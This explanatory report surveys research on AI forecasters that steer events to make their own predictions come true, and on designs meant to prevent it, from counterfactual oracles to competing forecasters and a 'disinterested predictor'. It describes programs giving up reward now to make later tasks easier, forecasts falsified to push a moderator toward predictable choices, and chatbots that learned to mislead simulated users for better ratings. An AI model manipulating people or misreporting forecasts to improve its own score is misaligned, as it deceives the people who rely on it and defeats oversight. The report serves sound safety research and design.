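In the first test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. A program could therefore score worse in one round to make the next one easier to predict.

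With ordinary gradient descent, programs almost never took this opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly changing their training settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. The scoring hadn't changed, but selection now favoured programs that had made their own tasks easier.

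The second test was a game in which a program played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next reward by a full point. The researchers trained the program to maximize only the immediate reward, so the correct behavior was never to cooperate. Basic reinforcement learning passed this test too, and population-based training again often failed.

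Another method, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without a population, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. If a program usually repeats its last move, the bonus from cooperating earlier tends to arrive when the program is cooperating again, and Q-learning wrongly attributes the bonus to the current move. Training a forecaster to maximize only its next score is therefore not guaranteed to prevent steering.

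Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted which article a user would click. By design, showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who weren't interested in what they saw became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did.

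These were tiny programs in worlds built to make steering easy, so we can infer little about language models from their failure rates. But the experiments show that a change in the training method can introduce steering even when the measure of success stays the same. *ai mistake seeding* describes a similar but still hypothetical possibility for language models, in which an outer round of selection favours models that give up some reward now to earn more later.

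### Allowing for influence and exploiting it

Most language models learn to predict from old text, which doesn't reward steering. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that this doesn't rule out steering. The model's forecasts never affected its training data, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for taking their influence into account. The text also contains many examples of people reasoning about how predictions change events, and a model might apply that reasoning to its own forecasts.

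Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that looks for forecasts that will come true because it made them. If investors follow its forecasts, it could predict a fall in the stock market and be right because the prediction caused a sell-off. They also note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones, so a very capable model might favour highly stable worlds.

People would presumably refuse to follow a forecast that led to an obvious disaster, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that they might follow a harmful one that looked good to them. Even an outcome that everyone dislikes can come true if each person gains by acting on the forecast, as shareholders do when they sell before a crash. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible that a model would try to maximise accuracy, and that this would be dangerous, but they don't claim that models generally will.

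The main counterargument is that a forecaster can allow for its influence without exploiting it. On the forum, a forecaster has to consider how people will react to arrive at 33%. It exploits that reaction only if it chooses 0% because 0% scores better. A comment on *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* illustrates why some allowance is useful with the forecast "You aren't going to think about ice cream", which becomes false as soon as someone reads it.

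Another commenter there argues that gradient descent wouldn't teach a model to exploit its influence. If a model wrote a plea for help in place of the next word, the plea would be a bad prediction of that word, so the training step would make the plea less likely, even if it made later text easier to predict.

The post's author replies that steering could still arise as a side effect of faulty reasoning. For example, a forecaster might work out that reporting a 70% risk would lead a moderator to lock the thread. If it thinks locked threads are rare, it should conclude that this one is more likely than usual to be locked. But it might instead lower its forecast to avoid the unlikely result, which would mean choosing the forecast by its consequences. A similar exchange under *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* ends with the suggestion that the best predictor may be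 a general-purpose planner, because planners can handle more kinds of problem than simple rules can.

The counterargument is fairly convincing for models that learn only from old text and have just one honest forecast available. It is weaker in cases like the bank run, where a forecaster that never compares scores must still pick one of three honest answers, and its choice helps determine whether the bank survives. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* also warns that a forecaster whose training ignores its influence may still change outcomes while finding a forecast that comes true.

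### What language models have done

A brief search found no case of a language model steering people or events to make its forecasts come true. It also found no experiment that tested for this directly, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that models don't do it.

The closest recent test is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which asked language models to forecast how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or lie under pressure, and compared the forecasts with what the models did. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their forecasts of how "capable AI agents in general" would behave matched their own behaviour just as well.

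Fine-tuning a model on its own record taught it to make some narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. Fine-tuning can alter behaviour in many ways, so this doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour to match its forecasts. But the result does raise a problem for a chatbot that forecasts its own conversations. Its replies are part of what it forecasts, so it could become more accurate by behaving more predictably, even if the other person never sees a forecast.

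Language models can learn to influence people when training rewards it. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to mislead simulated users because doing so earned them better ratings. The chatbots were rewarded for approval, and nobody has shown that rewarding accurate forecasts has the same effect.

Developers may already be rewarding models for accurate forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites a paper called *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future*. Such training would reward steering only if the forecasts could affect the events, for example because people saw them in time to react.

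A direct test could use reinforcement learning to train two copies of a language model to forecast similar conversations. Participants would see only the first copy's forecasts. If that copy learned to steer, its forecasts would probably drift away from the attack rates that followed.

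## Designs for predicting without influencing

A forecaster can benefit from steering only if people react to its forecasts and their reactions affect its score or training. Designers can break this feedback loop in several places, for example by hiding some forecasts or changing how forecasts are scored. Most of these designs exist only as mathematics and small simulations, but conversation forecasters could already use parts of them.

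### Learning only from forecasts nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that can do nothing except answer questions. It can still influence people through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads:

1. The oracle makes a forecast, and chance decides whether people see it.
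2. If they do, the oracle's reward is zero, whatever happens next.
3. If they don't, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to report the outcome it expects if nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted one. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for visible ones, because visible ones pushed profits 30% above the prediction. The only visible prediction that would have come true for this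 company was 10.5, and the training didn't reward the network for finding it.

A derailment forecaster trained this way would have the same problem. Suppose again that hiding the forecast has the same effect as showing 0%, on the made-up forum where a forecast of p leads 0.2 + 0.4p of conversations to derail into attacks. The forecaster learns to predict 20%, but when people see that forecast, 28% of conversations derail. If forecasts calm people instead, and the rate is 0.6 − 0.4p, it learns to predict 60% and only 36% derail.

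The 60% estimates what will happen if nobody does anything, which might be what a moderator wants to know. It would mislead a participant who took it as the real risk. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this objection to counterfactual answers in general, since anyone who has read one is no longer in the situation it describes.

The method can also fail when there are several forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking another the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Derailment forecasters make a new forecast after every comment, so hiding a single forecast isn't enough. If the forecast made after the third comment is hidden but people see the one made after the fourth, the visible forecast can affect the outcome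 used to score the hidden one. The system should therefore hide either all of a conversation's forecasts or none.

Learning is slow, too. If a forum hides forecasts in 5% of conversations, it needs 200,000 conversations to get 10,000 training examples.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A derailment alert is close to this, because it is either on or off. That leaves little room for a manipulative message, but the alert can still start or prevent a fight.

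### Forecasting the result of each response

A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each possible response. In the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, every simple forecast was wrong because the government ordered social distancing whenever the forecast was high. The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting a wave without distancing and no wave with it, which is correct whatever the government decides.

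This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response:

P(outcome | response, forecast shown) = P(outcome | response)

The condition is fairly plausible if only a moderator sees the forecast and chooses between locking a thread and leaving it open. It is much less plausible if the participants see the forecast, because their "response" is then everything they write afterward. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice. They prove that if it holds and every response occurs at least sometimes, retraining once on enough data gives correct forecasts that further retraining won't change.

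Even then, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work, which we can apply to a moderator who wants a discussion to end on good terms. Mediating achieves this 50% of the time, and posting a reminder of the rules 25%. The moderator picks whichever response has the better forecast.

| Forecast for mediating | Forecast for a reminder | What the moderator does | Expected Brier score |
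|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Mediates | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Posts a reminder | 0.19 |

The false forecast gets the better score because it leads the moderator to choose the response with the more predictable result. The moderator never mediates, so nobody finds out that the 20% was wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts when people may choose their responses however they like, and they offer two fixes.

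One design rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the conversation turns out. In the example, it could get one point for a good ending plus a bonus for accuracy. As long as the bonus is always worth less than 0.25 points, the difference between the two responses, the forecaster no longer gains by steering the moderator towards the reminder. But someone has to put a value on every ending, and the forecaster's reward now depends directly on the outcome. That may suit an adviser, but it fits poorly with the aim of keeping a forecaster neutral.

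The other repair is to stop rewarding predictability. Only one term of the expected Brier score, (p − q)², measures the forecaster's error. If the forum scored that term alone, the honest forecast of 33% would get a perfect 0 and the steering forecast of 0% would get 0.04. Nobody knows q, but the forum can estimate the error from n conversations with the same forecast:

estimated error = (observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / (n − 1)

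If 4 out of 10 conversations with a forecast of 30% derail, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.027 = −0.017. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate is correct on average, which is enough for the proof. Boeken and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

On a real forum, the conversations in each group would also have to be alike from the start. Otherwise a forecaster could get a perfect score by giving every conversation the average rate. The repair also gives all honest forecasts the same score. In the example of the bank, where forecasts of 10% and 90% both come true, the score no longer depends on which outcome is more predictable, but it doesn't favour the forecast that saves the bank either.

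### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the reward for predictability without having to estimate it. Two or more forecasters predict the result of each response, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the difference is

[(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²

The uncertainty of the outcome, q(1 − q), cancels out, so a forecaster that steers the moderator towards a predictable response helps its rival as much as itself.

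When the forecasters disagree, the moderator also needs a rule for choosing between them, and one that works is to believe the more favourable forecast for each response. If one forecaster says mediating succeeds 20% of the time and the other correctly says 50%, the moderator mediates, and the first forecaster loses for being 30 points off. Exaggerating doesn't help either. A forecaster that gives the reminder a 90% chance can get the moderator to post it, but then loses to a rival that said 25%.

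Hudson proves that with this rule, the moderator chooses the best response in every equilibrium (a situation where no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report). Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives this guarantee. Unlike rewarding good results, the competition doesn't require anyone to put a value on each outcome.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but real ones would have different information and make different mistakes. The responses also have to be specific, because "step in" covers many possible messages and a forecast could influence which one the moderator writes. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly comparing two halves of it, so choosing among 1,024 possible messages would take ten comparisons.

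The experiments used the same artificial world in which an ordinary network learned to push a simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions. Networks trained to compete didn't learn to do this. Their accuracy across all eight actions kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's results.

Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to do it. Training a network against an identical copy worked about as well as training it with its influence on the decision removed. Steering fell faster and further when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to make the competing predictions differ slightly. The results are encouraging, but nobody seems to have tried the method on language models or real decisions.

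### Answering with a range

Heitzig doesn't try to remove influence, because people consult a forecaster to be influenced by its answers. The problem is that several answers may be self-fulfilling, and the forecaster has to choose among them. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, so choosing one partly decides the startup's future.

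Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here C′ is any part of the set that readers might focus on, and f(C′) is the chance of success if they treat that part as the answer. Whichever part they choose, the resulting probability is in the set, and every probability in the set can result from some such choice. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest such set. The forecaster must always report that one, so it has no choice about what to report.

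If the answer has to be an interval, it is often easy to calculate. On the made-up forum where forecasts provoke people, the interval runs from 20%, the attack rate when nobody sees a forecast, to 33%, the forecast that matches the attack rate once people see it. This result assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the risk, so it doesn't cover warnings that calm people.

The smallest set can leave out some self-fulfilling answers. In a worked version of the startup example, the founder has a 40% chance of success without any forecast. Repeatedly updating the forecast from there lowers it to 10%, so the smallest set contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. Heitzig therefore offers a second version that must include every self-fulfilling value. It reports 10% to 90%, which treats them all equally but gives the founder very little information. Hearing that range leaves the startup with about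 a 41% chance, almost the same as hearing nothing.

A person still has to choose between the two versions. The bigger difficulty is finding f, which describes how people would react to every possible set, including sets nobody has announced. Researchers haven't even measured how people in arguments react to different single forecasts, so this design is far from practical use.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

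The Scientist AI programme aims to build a powerful system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggested asking the system to assume that its answer will have no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. The counterfactual oracle applies the same idea to the reward instead of the question. But if the assumption contradicts everything in the training data, the data can't determine the answer. The proposal also suggested having a second copy of the system check whether revealing an answer could do harm.

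The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build an alternative to today's AI models, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the work was still under way in November 2026.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that can take its own influence into account. The design starts with the training data, which record statements as things people said, not as facts. When someone in an argument writes "you're lying", the predictor has to work out what probably explains the remark, instead of learning to make similar remarks.

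The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and training must not reward it for anything its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on live outcomes, as well as the more ordinary practice of releasing several versions and keeping whichever proves most accurate. The developers can add observed consequences to the dataset for a later training run.

An outer system, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to release. It follows explicit rules that people can audit. For a derailment forecast, it would look for a number q that is still correct after people have seen it:

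q = P(attack | do(show q))

If several numbers qualify, the scaffold can choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, it would announce 10% rather than 90%. This is still steering, but the rule is written down, so people can inspect and object to it. Heitzig suggests using the smallest self-consistent set instead, which doesn't require judging which outcome is better.

The scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It compares the odds of harm if it releases the forecast with the odds if it doesn't:

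increase = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

On the made-up forum, releasing the correct forecast of 33% raises the attack rate from 20% to 33%. The odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, so the log-odds rise by ln 2, about 0.69. If the designers set the limit at 0.5, this increase exceeds it and the scaffold withholds the forecast.

### Why training shouldn't produce a dangerous predictor

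Even if consequences are kept out of training, a dangerous predictor could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm would require a long series of coordinated errors.

One example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users through 100 critical replies each, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

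That number is much less reassuring than it looks, because errors often go together. A predictor that always underestimated the danger of flattery could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, without any hidden goal. Something similar happened with GPT-4, whose forecasts in FortUne Dial were too low for many kinds of unhappy ending. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence:

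P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem's strength depends on C and R, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours harmful predictors. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R is too large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

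A capable predictor might also contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. As a partial solution, Bengio and colleagues propose that it reason through explicit statements in ordinary language and use the statements' estimated probabilities in its forecast. A misleading explanation would then tend to make the forecast less accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this method doesn't expose knowledge the predictor can't express in words.

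The argument doesn't cover misuse of accurate forecasts or agents built around the predictor. It also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, which are probably the most common problem for a derailment forecaster. No one has finished a method for preparing the training data or tested the whole design experimentally. Bengio and colleagues also don't want to start from an existing language model, so a forum couldn't simply convert Gemma2 into a disinterested predictor.

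### What conversation forecasters can do now

A forum can train its forecaster offline, on conversations that have already ended. It should also use old conversations to choose between versions of the forecaster, because the version that is most accurate after launch may be the one that best steers conversations toward its own forecasts.

Offline training isn't enough once the forecaster is live, because new logs contain people's reactions to its forecasts. The logs should therefore record which forecasts people saw. The next version can then learn from conversations in which nobody saw a forecast, or treat the displayed forecast as a possible cause of what followed.

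Before launching a forecaster, a forum can run a silent trial, in which the forecaster reads live conversations and records its forecasts but shows them to nobody. That includes moderators, because their decisions affect both the conversations and the labels. The trial would show how many false alerts the forecaster raises at the forum's real attack rate. Benchmarks can't show this because half of their conversations end in attacks.

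The trial has to be fairly large. If 5% of conversations derail, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 that do, and a measured recall of 76% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 5,000 conversations, the margin would be about 5 points. A brief search found no published silent trial of a conversation forecaster, even though it would be one of the cheapest and safest tests.

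After launch, the forum can keep withholding all forecasts in a random share of conversations to measure the effect of the warnings and to supply the kind of training data the counterfactual oracle needs. On a forum with 10,000 conversations a month, a 10% share would give 1,000 conversations and, at the same attack rate, about 50 attacks. If warnings prevent a fifth of attacks, they could have prevented about ten of those 50. To allow fewer preventable attacks, the forum might reduce the share once it has a good estimate of the effect.

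A forum that also runs a chatbot should keep the forecaster separate from the system that writes replies. Using different models isn't enough if the forecaster's scores still appear in the chatbot's prompt, or if developers use those scores to rank the chatbot's drafts or reward it in training. In each case, the forecasts would help steer the conversation.

A little steering is sometimes useful, for instance to stop a chatbot from posting something likely to start a fight. Vetoing the worst drafts steers the conversation much less than choosing the best one. If the forecaster's scores for the drafts are normally distributed, the best of 12 drafts scores 1.63 standard deviations above the mean on average. Blocking only the worst 10% and sending a random draft from the rest raises the average score by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly an eighth as much. The effect can still add up over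 a long conversation, so developers should log the blocked drafts and check what kinds of reply the veto removes.
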